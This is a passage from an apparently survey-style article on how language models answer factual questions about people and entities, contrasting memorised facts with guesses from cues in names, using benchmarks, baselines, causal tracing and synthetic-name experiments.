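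Facts used to tune a prompt can help predict the answers to separate test facts of the same kind. Researchers who tuned prompts to get more facts out of BERT had assumed otherwise, for example that knowing Dante's birthplace wouldn't help predict John Donne's. Zhong and colleagues tested this assumption on the LAMA benchmark with two simple predictors that had no pretraining. One always gave the most common value in the training facts and was right on 17.3% of LAMA. The other also counted which values went with which words in a name, and was right on 24.6%. Counting words raised accuracy from 8.9% to 62.0% for products and their manufacturers. For membership of organisations, it raised accuracy from 2.2% to 59.6%, apparently because anything with "football" in its name was likely to be a member of FIFA.

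Zhong and colleagues also developed their own way of tuning prompts, which raised BERT's accuracy on LAMA from 31.1% to 48.6%. To test whether the prompts themselves had learned some of the answers, they tuned prompts for a BERT with random parameters, which can't have stored any facts. It still got 19.9% of the questions right, compared with 50.8% for the pretrained BERT on the same questions. Nearly all of the random model's correct answers were the most common value. When they randomised only the token vectors and kept the other pretrained parameters, the tuned prompts also used words in names, and this version got 45.8% of the membership questions right.

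The difference between 50.8% and 19.9% does not measure the share of facts that BERT remembered, because a pretrained model may make better use of patterns in the training facts than a random one. To account for this, Zhong and colleagues divided LAMA into 10,546 easy questions, which at least one of three control models had answered correctly, and 23,493 hard ones. Their tuned prompts raised accuracy by 34 points on the easy questions and 9 points on the hard ones. Much of the apparent gain in knowledge was therefore on questions that a model could answer from patterns.

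A small change in wording can alter a model's default answer. When a prompt ended in "has the position of a ..." instead of "has the position of ...", the share of people BERT called a bishop rose from 9.5% to 50.9%. The true share was 27.3%.

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, studied these defaults with a dataset called WIKI-UNI. It covers the same 41 kinds of fact as the Wikidata part of LAMA, but within each kind, every answer is correct equally often. BERT-large's accuracy fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI. BERT's five most frequent answers for each kind of fact made up 52% of its predictions on WIKI-UNI, although the five most common correct answers covered only 8% of the questions. Cao and colleagues also hid the entity's name, leaving only a sentence like "... was born in ...". For more than half of the kinds of fact, the distribution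 of BERT's answers without names had a correlation above 0.6 with the distribution with names.

They conclude that BERT mostly guesses from the prompt, with a moderate influence from the name. But two sets of answers can have similar overall distributions even if the name strongly affects which person gets which answer. The accuracy figures also allow a reading more favorable to BERT. Always giving the most common answer would be right 22.0% of the time on LAMA but only 1.7% on WIKI-UNI, so BERT beat this baseline by about 8 points on LAMA and about 15 on WIKI-UNI. BERT was therefore using something about the entities, but a balanced dataset can't show whether that was their names or stored facts.

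### The same entity under another name

A remembered fact should stay the same when the entity is called by another name, as long as the model still recognises the entity, whereas a guess should change with the cues in the name. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 15,888 pairs of questions that differed only in the name used for the entity. The alternative names came from Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who looks up "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*.

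Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, correctly answered that David Guetta is a DJ but gave "actor" for Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms. Sometimes the model did better with the less usual name. It answered "baseball" for the footballer José García Castro but answered correctly when he was called Pepillo II. All 13 models got some entities right under one name and wrong under another. They were most consistent when only the spelling differed and least consistent with aliases and abbreviations.

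In a preliminary test on 14,489 pairs, Pythia-12B was right under one name and wrong under the other in 23.7% of them. This figure looks low partly because the model was wrong under both names in almost half of the pairs. Of the 7,106 pairs it got right under the usual name, it got 2,821 (40%) wrong under the alternative name.

These 2,821 answers weren't necessarily guesses, because a model may remember a fact about a person but fail to recognise the alias. When Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B directly whether two names belonged to the same entity, its accuracy was 52%, with matching and non-matching pairs weighted equally so that chance was 50%. A correct answer under both names is better evidence of memory, but only if the second name lacks the cues of the first. Changing "J. M. Coetzee" to "J M Coetzee", for example, leaves all the cues in place.

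Nishida and colleagues also counted how often each entity occurred in the training text of ten models, both under the name in the question and under any name. All ten models tended to be more accurate on entities with more mentions overall, even after adjusting for how common the particular name was. Mentions under other names shouldn't help a model that answers only from the name in the question, so this result suggests that models connect some facts to an entity across its names. However, the partial correlations were small, between 0.06 and 0.15, and often-mentioned entities may be easier for other reasons.

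### What each test can show

The most direct way to rule out memory is to keep an entity out of the training data, as Lu and colleagues did with companies. If someone else trained the model, researchers can instead test it on facts from text written after its training. In *BERT-kNN*, Kassner and Schütze (2020) tested BERT on 34,637 facts from Wikipedia pages created in 2020, after its training. It was right 18.8% of the time, compared with 29.1% on LAMA's Wikidata questions. They conclude that BERT had to guess the newer facts. Some of the new pages may have been about older subjects that BERT had read about elsewhere, but the result suggests that guessing can account for much of a score like BERT's.

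Each test rules out a different explanation:

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-value baseline | Whether a model does better than always giving the most common value | Whether the rest of its accuracy comes from names or memory |
| Name-only baseline: a predictor that learns only from other entities' names and values | A minimum for how much names reveal | Whether the model knows cues that the baseline missed |
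| Misleading names | Whether a cue can outweigh what the model has stored | Whether a wrong answer hides a weak memory, or a right one is just the default |
| Synthetic names | What a name suggests when there is no bearer to remember | Whether the model also remembers a real person with a similar name |
| Alternative names | Whether an answer survives when the cues change | Whether a failure means a guess or an unrecognised alias |
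| Split by entity | How accurate a model is without any stored facts about an entity | Which answers about the training entities it remembered |

### One case through all six tests

LAMA has 977 questions about people's native languages, including those about Marais and Ceccaldi. BERT-base answered 72.2% of them correctly.

A majority-value baseline that always answers French is right for 60.1% of these people, and BERT beats it by only 12 points. BERT's correct answer for Marais is therefore weak evidence that it remembered the fact, since both his name and the most common answer would lead to French.

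For a name-only baseline, Zhong and colleagues replaced BERT's token vectors with random ones and then trained the model on the native languages of about 800 other people. It reached 63.5%. Rearranging the formula used above for the company data gives a rough estimate of how much BERT remembered. If a model has accuracy a and guesses correctly on a share g of the facts it doesn't remember, the share it remembers is

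k = (a − g) / (1 − g)

With a = 72.2% and g = 63.5%, k is 24%. But 800 people are too few to learn most surnames from, and BERT was trained on all of English Wikipedia. If a better name-only predictor reached 70%, the estimate of k would fall to 7%. BERT was also right on 64% of the 309 native-language questions that all three control models missed. It may have remembered those facts or guessed from cues, such as the Swedish surname Nilsson, that the control models could not have learned.

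Misleading and unhelpful names give clearer evidence. The two filters left 415 of the 977 questions, on which BERT's accuracy was 45.8% with names and 81.9% with entity vectors. The totals imply that its accuracy on the 562 deleted questions was about 92% with names and 89% with entity vectors. The two versions did about equally well where names helped, but the version with names did 36 points worse on the remaining questions, so BERT must have relied heavily on names.

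BERT's answer for Ceccaldi, Italian, fits a guess from the name, since it matches his surname and not the most common answer. French would have been harder to interpret, because BERT might have remembered Ceccaldi, used his first name or given the most common answer. A better test of memory would use a person whose correct language is neither the one their name suggests nor the most common answer for their group.

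The other three tests would require new experiments. For a synthetic name, researchers could pair "Jean" with another French surname and check that no well-known person has that name. If BERT gave French about the same probability for both names, the name "Jean Marais" would be enough to explain its answer about the actor, though BERT might also have memorized the fact. A higher probability for the real actor would suggest memorization, unless "Marais" is a stronger cue than the new surname. Using many invented names, as Dasanaike did with voters, reduces the effect of any one name.

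An alternative name for Marais would be useful only if it didn't sound French. Even then, BERT could get the answer right by guessing a common language, so this test works better for people who speak a less common one.

To split by entity, researchers would train two copies of BERT, one on the full text and one without any passage about Marais. Any consistent difference in the probability they assign to French would measure the effect of those passages. This method comes closest to settling the question for one person, but it requires a full training run and a way to find every mention of him. Researchers could hold out many people in the same run, then compare the two copies' accuracy on them to measure how much of BERT's accuracy depends on having read about a person.

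### Controls in recent benchmarks

Some benchmarks published in 2026 include such controls, but there is no standard set. Nishida and colleagues note that tests of factual memory typically use only one name for each entity.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, chooses questions whose answers are hard to guess. The benchmark uses 1,400 questions about increasingly obscure facts to estimate how many parameters a model has, so lucky guesses would make models look larger than they are. For 345 questions about computer scientists, the model must give the person's research field and a checkable detail, such as a paper title or a co-author. A plausible field alone gets no credit. Li leaves out AI researchers, whose field is too easy to predict, and people whose names are easily confused with others'. Many other questions ask for the year an institution was founded, which is usually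 hard to guess, although a few sports clubs, such as TSV 1860 Munich, have the year in their names.

Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, combine a similar rule with invented names. They asked 36 models what they knew about 4,685 people, tools, papers and other entities. Another model judged the answers and gave credit only for a specific, correct fact that wasn't guessable. A person's nationality didn't count, nor did an employer revealed by the name. Models earned credit in at most 2% of cases for invented people and tools. The figure was 6% for invented papers, because a descriptive title lets a model guess what the paper contains. Li and Shi subtract this amount where it matters. The prompt invited models to answer "unknown", so these figures don't measure how much a model could have inferred if it had been forced to answer.

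In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) made a stricter comparison. They matched each of 995 public figures with up to four other names: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, one that differed by a single edit, and an unrelated synthetic name. They put all the names into the same short texts, such as one about a person who has joined a choir, and asked three commercial models for the person's occupation, age group and country. The texts didn't give this information, and the researchers had instructed the models to say so when it was missing.

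Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always followed that instruction for these three attributes. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the public figure's real occupation in 17.0% of cases, age group in 14.9% and country in 6.8%. It never did so for synthetic names or for names that shared only the figure's first name or surname, and it did so about 1% of the time for names with a single edit. These answers must therefore have come from what the model remembered about the person, not from parts of the name. However, all three models sometimes inferred gender from synthetic names too.

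GPT-5.6 Luna was instructed not to guess, so the zeros don't show that it can't infer anything from a name. It may well associate a surname with a country, but not strongly enough to answer against instructions. The experiment shows where the unsupported answers came from, but measuring how much the model can infer from names would require asking it to guess.

Wang and Song also simply asked the models whether they knew each person. The models answered yes for 93% to 99% of the public figures, but also for 5% to 20% of the synthetic names. Some of those synthetic names may belong to real people, since Wang and Song excluded only the names of well-known people. Even so, a yes answer is not reliable evidence that a model has stored any facts about the person.

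## What happens inside a model when it answers from the name?

The tests so far rely on a model's answers. Researchers can also measure what a model computes between the name and the answer, which might show whether it recalled a fact about Jean Marais or only used the cue in "Jean". But most of this research is about recall, and researchers often assumed that a correct answer had been recalled.

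### How information moves through the layers

A transformer processes text in a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 of them. For each token, the model keeps a state, which starts out as the token's own vector and changes in every layer. Each layer first applies attention, which copies information from the states of earlier tokens. It then applies a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token's state separately. Both add their output to the state x:

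x′ = x + attention(x and the earlier states)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

After the last layer, the model turns the state of the final token into probabilities for the next one.

In GPT-2, information only moves forwards through the text. In the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in", the state of "Astrid" can't contain anything about "Lindgren", so the last token of the surname is the first place where the model can combine the whole name. But the model predicts the answer from the state of "in", so attention must carry whatever the model has drawn from the name to that token, either directly or through the words in between.

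Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, sum up earlier findings on recall. Early layers add information about the entity to the last token of its name, attention in the middle layers passes this information to the final token, and the upper layers pick out the attribute that the prompt asks for. The studies behind this account looked mainly at prompts that models completed correctly. But a model can correctly answer "Sweden" for the author Astrid Lindgren just because her name sounds Swedish.

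### Sorting the answers first

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, developed a method called PRISM to separate such guesses from recall before examining the model. It applies three criteria:

1. The prompt must ask for a fact, and the answer must be of the right type. A place is a valid answer for a birthplace, but "the" isn't.
2. The prediction must be confident. It has to be among the model's top three for at least five wordings of the prompt, such as "was born in" and "is originally from".
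3. The prediction must rest on a memorised fact and not on a heuristic, meaning a surface cue in the name or the prompt.

Saynova and colleagues used three filters to detect heuristics. The first checks whether the answer overlaps with the name. The second, adapted from the name filter behind LAMA-UHN, prompts the model for the city or country where the name is common and flags the answer if it is among the model's top ten predictions. The third replaces the name with a word like "He" or "It" and flags the answer if the model still gives it, which they call prompt bias. They also used Wikipedia page views from 2019 to estimate whether a model was likely to have memorised facts about an entity.

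For each model, they collected four groups of samples. The figures here are for GPT-2 XL:

| Group | Entities and answers | Example | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Well-known real entities; confident, correct answers that no filter flagged | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of": Singapore | 1,322 |
| Heuristics | Synthetic names; confident answers that exactly one filter flagged | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of": Japan | 8,352 |
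| Guesswork | Obscure real entities; answers that appeared for only one wording | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in": Russia (the correct answer is Berlin) | 3,282 |
| Ordinary text | Wikipedia sentences that don't continue with a fact | "Nara also enjoyed success in": the | 1,000 |

For questions about people, Saynova and colleagues generated 1,000 synthetic names in the style of the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons and 200 each in German, Korean, Russian, French and Japanese. They removed any name that exactly matched a Wikidata entry.

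The filters still missed some cues. GPT-2 XL placed the invented Nina Schopenhauer in philosophy and Roch Chagnon in anthropology, probably because of the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer and the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. Saynova and colleagues left such cases out of the heuristics group because no filter had flagged them. The filters could also have missed cues in the exact-recall group. For example, Ong is a common surname in Singapore, so GPT-2 XL may have guessed Thomas Ong's citizenship from his name.

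### What earlier studies had counted as recall

Saynova and colleagues also applied their filters to CounterFact, a dataset that researchers often use to study recall. Earlier work was based on 1,209 CounterFact facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The model probably relied on heuristics for 510 of these: prompt bias for 335, name bias for 155 and both for 20. The name filter could check only 205 of the facts and flagged 175 of those.

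About 365 of the 1,209 facts concerned entities with so few page views that the model was unlikely to have memorised them. The filters flagged only about half of these, which suggests that the filters missed other cues. The remaining 478 facts, or 40%, were about better-known entities and showed no sign of a heuristic.

As with the LAMA-UHN filters, a flag shows only that a cue was available. The model may not have used it. The 478 unflagged facts may also include lucky guesses, because CounterFact has only one wording for each fact, which leaves no way to check the model's confidence. Some prompts also give away the answer. One asks which sport a person plays and ends with "ice", so "hockey" is a good guess whoever the person is.

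### Causal tracing

Causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, measures which parts of a model matter for an answer. Researchers run the model three times on the same prompt. In the first, a normal run, they record every state and the probability of the answer. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors of the name's tokens, which usually makes the answer much less likely. In the third, they add the same noise but restore one part of the computation, such as an MLP's output at one token, to its value from the normal run. If the answer becomes likely again, that part carried information that the noise had destroyed.

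Saynova and colleagues express the effect as the share of the lost probability that comes back:

effect = (P_restored − P_noisy) / |P_normal − P_noisy|

Suppose the answer "Singapore" has a probability of 60% in the normal run and 10% with noise. If restoring one MLP's output raises the probability to 40%, that recovers 30 of the 50 percentage points lost, so the effect is 0.6.

For exact recall, the effect peaked clearly in the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the name. Meng and colleagues had reported the same peak and interpreted it as the place where the model looks up the fact. No other group had this peak. For guesswork and ordinary text, the late layers at the final token of the prompt mattered most. For heuristics, no single place stood out, although the last name token mattered more than it did for ordinary text. Results were similar for Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13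 billion parameters.

When Saynova and colleagues mixed samples of exact recall, heuristics and guesswork in roughly equal parts, the peak reappeared in the average. A researcher who saw only the average might conclude that the model had recalled every answer, although two-thirds of the samples came from groups without the peak.

The method works less well for answers that don't depend on the name, which is a particular problem for prompt bias. If noise lowers an answer's probability only from 20% to 19%, there is almost nothing to restore, and small fluctuations can make the effect look large or negative. The patterns also changed when Saynova and colleagues used low-probability answers, so some of the differences between groups may come from how probable the answers were.

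### Cutting off the name

A second method blocks attention from the final token to the name, so that the final token can't receive information from the name directly. Saynova and colleagues did this in GPT-2 XL for nine neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much the answer's probability fell:

| Group | Where restoring information helped most | Largest fall when they blocked the name |
|---|---|---|
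| Exact recall | Middle-layer MLPs at the last name token | About 80% |
| Guesswork | Late layers at the final token | About 40% |
| Ordinary text | Late layers at the final token | About 7% |
| Heuristics | No clear peak | Hardly any |

The result for heuristics is puzzling. If GPT-2 XL calls Hirashima Hideyoshi a citizen of Japan because the name sounds Japanese, cutting off the name should make "Japan" much less likely.

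Part of the explanation is that the heuristics group mixes name bias with prompt bias, which an appendix to the paper separates. Blocking the name clearly raised the probability of answers that came from prompt bias. For example, GPT-2 XL's answer for the invented Balo Windhair was Canada, which is also one of its usual answers when the prompt has "He" or "She" in place of a name. With the name blocked, it can no longer steer the model away from such a default. For answers that the paper attributes to name bias, blocking the name lowered the probability, as expected. These opposite changes partly cancel out in the average.

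But the fall for name bias was only slight, so mixing can't be the whole explanation. Saynova and colleagues write that the small size of these effects needs deeper analysis. Default answers are unlikely to explain it. The researchers kept only samples that triggered a single filter, so no answer in the name-bias set was among the model's top ten for "He" or "She".

Some of the labels may be wrong. Half of the invented people have fantasy names, which may contain no real cue to a country. The filter prompts GPT-2 XL for countries where "Serok Nuvrome" is a common name, but the top ten may be the countries it would list for any strange name. Ukraine, its answer for Serok Nuvrome's citizenship, would then be labeled name bias even though it depended little on the name.

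The cue may also have reached the final token by another route. Each test blocked only nine of the 48 layers, and a Japanese surname may be recognisable from the first layers onwards, so attention could have passed the cue along before or after the blocked layers. It could also have passed the cue to the final token through a word like "citizenship". In the heuristics group, the largest fall, about 20%, came from blocking words other than the name in the early and middle layers. That would fit an indirect route, but also answers that depend on those words themselves.

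A more direct test would use only names with a clear origin and swap the model's hidden states for those names between prompts. If replacing a Russian name's states with a Korean name's changed the answer from Russia to Korea, that would show that the answer depends on the name. Repeating the swap at each layer would show where the model uses the name as a cue.

Cheang and colleagues blocked attention to names in newer models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and measured how much all of each model's probabilities changed. Of Llama 3's 8,787 wrong answers, only 1,406 depended on the name more than the average correct answer did. The other 7,381 included nearly all the wrong answers about the most obscure entities. For example, the model might say that an unknown Brenda Johnston was born in Portland.

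This agrees with the weak effect of names in the heuristics group, but it doesn't show that obscure names have no influence. The threshold was the average for correct answers, and many of those came from recall of well-known entities, which depends heavily on the name. An obscure name could have a modest influence and still fall below that threshold. Cheang and colleagues also counted every correct answer as recall, so their study can't show which correct answers were guessed from the name.

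### Can a trace identify a guess?

Saynova and colleagues trained a small neural network to identify each sample's group from the results of causal tracing. It was right for about 72% of the GPT-2 XL samples, 78% for the smaller Llama 2 and 74% for the larger one, compared with 25% for random guessing. For GPT-2 XL, the network labelled 180 of 250 exact-recall samples correctly and mistook 52 of the other 70 for heuristics samples. It mistook 28 of the 250 heuristics samples for exact recall.

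These figures don't show that a trace can reveal whether a model guessed a fact about a real person. The exact-recall group contains only real, fairly well-known entities and the heuristics group contains only invented ones, so the network could separate them by detecting whether the name was familiar. A fairer test would include obscure real people whose details the model guesses correctly from their names. GPT-2 XL's exact-recall samples are also rewordings of only 191 facts, so the network may have been tested on facts it was trained on, unless all the wordings of each fact were kept on the same side of the train-test split.

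### Signals of familiarity

Models have internal signals of whether a name is familiar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for them in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, using questions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong.

One study used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal state into a sum of recurring patterns, only a few of which are active at once. At the last token of a name, some patterns were active almost only for known entities, and others almost only for unknown ones. For example, one pattern was active for "Michael Jordan" and another for the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same patterns distinguished known from unknown entities across all four entity types, most clearly in the middle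 layers.

To test what these patterns do, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the model's state, a technique called steering. Adding the "unknown" pattern made the chat version of the smaller model refuse nearly every question about a set of unknown entities. It could also make the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" pattern had a weaker effect on refusals, but it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

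The patterns also affected attention. In the smaller Gemma model, the attention heads that extract attributes took less information from the names of unknown entities than from those of known ones. Adding the "unknown" pattern reduced attention to the name even when the entity was known. If GPT-2 XL works the same way, its attention to synthetic names would already be weaker, so blocking it would make less difference. This might help explain the puzzling result for heuristics, but the Gemma results alone can't establish that.

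In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the inner workings of Anthropic's small commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reports that the model by default declined to answer questions about unfamiliar names, such as the invented Michael Batkin. "Known entity" circuits could override this refusal, sometimes wrongly. A similar mechanism might explain the results of Li and Shi, who found that frontier models almost never appeared to recognize invented names. The few exceptions came mostly from smaller open-weight models.

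These findings concern recall and refusal, and don't show how a model uses a cue in a name when it does answer. A familiarity signal alone can't identify a name-based prediction, because a model may recognise a person and still guess their native language from the name. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their labels, since a model can guess attributes of an unfamiliar entity. A confident, correct answer about an unfamiliar name would be better evidence of name-based prediction.

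### Names with a token of their own

How easily a model can use a name may also depend on how the tokeniser splits it. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, give the example of "Emily", which can be a single token, and "Emilee", which a tokeniser may split into "Emi" and "lee". The vector for "Emily" can store associations with that name directly, while for "Emilee" the model has to combine pieces that also occur in other names.

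Nayeem and Rafiei checked nearly 500,000 first names from Florida's voter file against 12 tokenisers. Only 23,095 names were a single token in at least one tokeniser, and 4,052 were in all of them. Among the more common names, 49.8% of those associated with men were a single token in at least one tokeniser, compared with 25.7% of those associated with women. The figure was 47.2% for names associated with White voters and 17.6% for names associated with Black voters. Differences between the groups remained after accounting for the names' frequency and length.

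They then compared 200 pairs of names in three models. In each pair, one name was a single token and the other was split into two or three. The paired names were similar in frequency, length and association with gender and race. The prompts described situations such as a fellowship application, and the researchers measured the probabilities of adjectives like "excellent" and "lacking" in a middle layer. On average, single-token names raised the probability of adjectives indicating greater promise, competence, trustworthiness or medical concern by 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points. The weighted scores differed much more in Qwen3-4B than in Llama-3.1-8B, and one of the four differences went the other way in Ministral-3-3B.

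The average difference in one half of the pairs predicted most of the difference in the other half. Nayeem and Rafiei describe this as transfer to unseen names, meaning names they hadn't used to estimate the difference, but those names probably appeared in the models' training data. The result therefore shows that the difference isn't due to a few unusual names, not that a model can infer facts about an unfamiliar person.

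This study concerns names as cues to judgements about people, not to facts. It also can't establish that tokenisation causes the difference, because single-token names may be more common in the models' training text than names split into several tokens, even when both are equally common in Florida. Split names can still be useful cues to facts. Gemini classified voters by race accurately even when their surnames were missing from the Census list, and many names that rare probably don't have their own token.

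### Facts stored in an entity's vector

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, propose that models store all of an entity's attributes in its vector. The MLP then selects the one requested in the prompt, whereas in the lookup account it matches the entity with its attribute. The researchers prove that a one-layer transformer can store R attributes for each of N entities in this way if each vector has 6R log₂ N + 1 numbers. For 4,096 entities with 16 attributes each, that is 1,153 numbers per vector.

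Trained models needed far fewer numbers per entity vector: 128 were enough for perfect recall with 4,096 entities and 16 randomly assigned attributes. When the researchers fixed the entity vectors at random values, so that the rest of the model had to store the facts, perfect recall took 512. They also froze a trained model, assigned new random facts and calculated new entity vectors to match. The model could answer many questions about the new facts without further training, so its MLP must have learned to select attributes rather than just store particular facts.

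Because the facts were random, these experiments test only recall, but they suggest how errors of recall might differ from wrong guesses. When the vectors were too small, the model mostly erred by giving another attribute of the same entity (84% of errors with vectors of 48 numbers). A wrong guess from a name would more often give the right kind of attribute but the wrong value, such as Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi's native language.

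Ravfogel and colleagues also tested five pretrained models on real facts, where names may have served as cues. They trained a linear map on 80% of the entities to predict attributes from the model's internal states for a name, then tested it on the rest. Their score was the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, so a correct answer in second place counted as 0.5. For people, the score was about 0.44 using the token vectors before any attention or MLP, and 0.69 at the best layer.

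Different people share many name tokens, so some of the 0.44 probably comes from cues in those tokens to attributes such as language and country. But the paper's table of these scores has no majority-value baseline, and always ranking the most common gender or language first could also score well. A distinctive surname token might also store facts about one famous person. The rise to 0.69 is just as hard to interpret, because later layers can both retrieve facts about the full name and combine the cues in its parts. Testing the same map on synthetic names would help separate retrieving facts from combining cues.

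## What goes wrong when the name points to the wrong value?

A model learns what tends to be true of people with certain kinds of names. This usually helps it predict facts about a person, but the model applies the same pattern to exceptions like Daniel Ceccaldi as confidently as to anyone else. It may do so even when the text it is given contains the correct value.

### Summaries that follow the name

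*You are grounded!* (2020), an early study of such errors, reports that language models associated some first names with famous people, so that "Trump" became a likely word after "Donald". Changing a name in a passage could also change a model's answers to questions about the passage.

The problem also affects summaries, as Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) showed in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* One article in their paper describes Jung Lee as a well-known French writer born in Paris. BART, a language model fine-tuned to summarise news, turned this into "Jung Lee is one of South Korea's best-known writers."

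To measure how often this happens, they collected the opening paragraphs of more than 9,000 Wikipedia biographies, each of which gives the person's nationality. They replaced the person's name with the name of someone from another country and left the rest of the text alone. A summary counted as a hallucination if it gave the nationality that went with the new name instead of the one in the text. They tested BART and a second model, PEGASUS, and also asked each model to name people's countries without any article:

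| Origin of the inserted name | Hallucinations, BART | Hallucinations, PEGASUS | BART's accuracy from the name alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 2.8% | 0.6% | 14.3% |
| Europe | 13.1% | 1.4% | 54.5% |
| Asia | 27.1% | 4.6% | 71.2% |
| Africa | 3.7% | 1.6% | 35.3% |

Both models tended to hallucinate more for countries whose people they could identify from names, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. The same associations that let BART guess a nationality correctly thus seem to have made it contradict the article. PEGASUS had weaker associations. It also copied about eight tokens at a time from the article, compared with two for BART, which gave it fewer chances to add unsupported details.

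The inserted names belonged to real people with Wikipedia pages, so BART could have memorized facts about them. But when Ladhak and colleagues used names from outside Wikipedia, the rates were still 26% for Chinese names and 32% for Vietnamese ones, compared with 4% for German and 2% for French, so memorized facts about particular people can't explain the pattern. One explanation they suggest is that Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese are each closely tied to one country, whereas a language like Swahili is spoken in several.

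Ladhak and colleagues reduced the errors by training fewer of BART's parameters. The overall error rate fell from 12.9% to 6.7% when they trained only small added modules called adapters, and to 4.6% when they trained only the last layer, although the last-layer version also copied more of the article. They write that the distribution of errors across countries stayed the same. Asian names had the highest error rate each time and European names the second highest, but the ratio between the two rates varied from 1.6 to 3.8.

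### Surnames that determine a birthplace

Researchers can't change how strongly real surnames predict nationality. Wang and colleagues therefore generated 20,000 fictional people, each with a first, middle and last name and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They assigned each surname a value of an attribute, such as a particular birth city. A person gets the surname's value with probability ρ, and otherwise gets a value drawn at random from all possible values.

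A random draw can also land on the surname's value. If there are K possible values, the surname's value is right for a new person with probability

P(right) = ρ + (1 − ρ) / K

With ρ = 0.9 and K = 100, this probability is 0.9 + 0.1 / 100 = 0.901. With ρ = 0, the surname is uninformative and the probability is 0.01.

Wang and colleagues trained models similar to GPT-2 on biographies of 10,000 of these people, with 50 differently worded texts for each person. They then asked the models only about birthplaces and tested whether several detectors could distinguish answers about people in the training data from answers about people the models had never seen. To create the unseen people, they changed the middle names of 2,000 people in the training data, so a seen and an unseen person could have the same first name and surname.

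Three of the detectors use the model's probabilities. One is perplexity, which for a one-token answer is 1 divided by the probability the model gave that answer. The other two measure how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. A fourth computes a score from the model's attention, and the fifth is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states.

Detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true answer. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores 0.5. Wang and colleagues plot AUROC against ρ but don't print most of the values. Some detectors did well at ρ = 0, which shows that the models could tell the altered names from the originals. Performance fell sharply as ρ rose, and at ρ = 0.9 most detectors worked poorly.

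The expected confidence levels help explain the fall. Suppose a model is certain of every fact it was trained on and gives the best possible probabilities for new people. At ρ = 0 and K = 100, its perplexity is 1 for a person from its training data and 100 for a new person. At ρ = 0.9, its perplexity for a new person is only 1.11. A real model's confidence in remembered facts varies by more than this small difference, so its perplexities for known and new people overlap. The models' answers also followed the surnames more often as ρ rose.

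The result was similar for SmolLM2-1.7B, a pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues trained it further on the biographies and ordinary web text. In this test, the unseen people were random new ones instead of altered versions of people in the training data.

Correlations that don't involve names can have the same effect. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues linked the wording of a question to the attribute it asked about. Perplexity's AUROC was about 1.0 without this link and fell sharply as the link grew stronger.

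### Models trained to say "I don't know"

Some developers train models to decline questions about things they don't know. Wang and colleagues tried this by adding questions about unseen people, with "I don't know" as the correct answer, as 12% of the fine-tuning data. They tested the models on 5,000 people from the training data and 5,000 new people whose names followed the same distribution, so that checking for certain surnames wouldn't be enough to determine whether to answer.

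As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about unfamiliar people and correctly answered fewer questions about people in their training data. Models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters all showed this decline, and it was no smaller in the larger ones. The curves again have no printed values.

In a more detailed test of one mid-sized model, the model almost never gave a wrong answer about known people. Nearly all of the lost accuracy came from replying "I don't know". The surname's value therefore rarely replaced a memorised fact. Instead, the model became worse at distinguishing known people from strangers, so it replied "I don't know" too often about known people and not often enough about strangers.

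The storage argument suggests a reason. Without a surname cue, a birthplace chosen from 100 cities takes log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits to store. At ρ = 0.9, the surname leaves only

−0.901 × log₂ 0.901 − 99 × 0.001 × log₂ 0.001 = 1.12 bits.

A model can thus predict most birthplaces without learning to distinguish people who share a surname, and it may never learn to do so reliably. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they found that training the model to refuse questions about some attributes didn't carry over to the others. This also suggests that the model hadn't learned a general signal that a person is unfamiliar.

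### Does a correct guess count as a hallucination?

In these synthetic experiments, an answer counts as a hallucination if the person was not in the training data, whether or not the answer is right. In the middle-name test, no answer could be right, because the altered people have no assigned birthplace. But the same rule would label a correct guess about a real person a hallucination if that person was not in the training data.

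This matters more as ρ rises. Suppose a model remembers 1,000 people perfectly and also answers questions about 1,000 strangers from the same population, always giving the surname's value. With 100 possible values, the two ways of counting give very different results:

| ρ | Hallucinations if every answer about a stranger counts | Hallucinations if only wrong answers count | Best possible AUROC if only wrong answers count |
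|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 990 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 495 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 99 | 0.76 |

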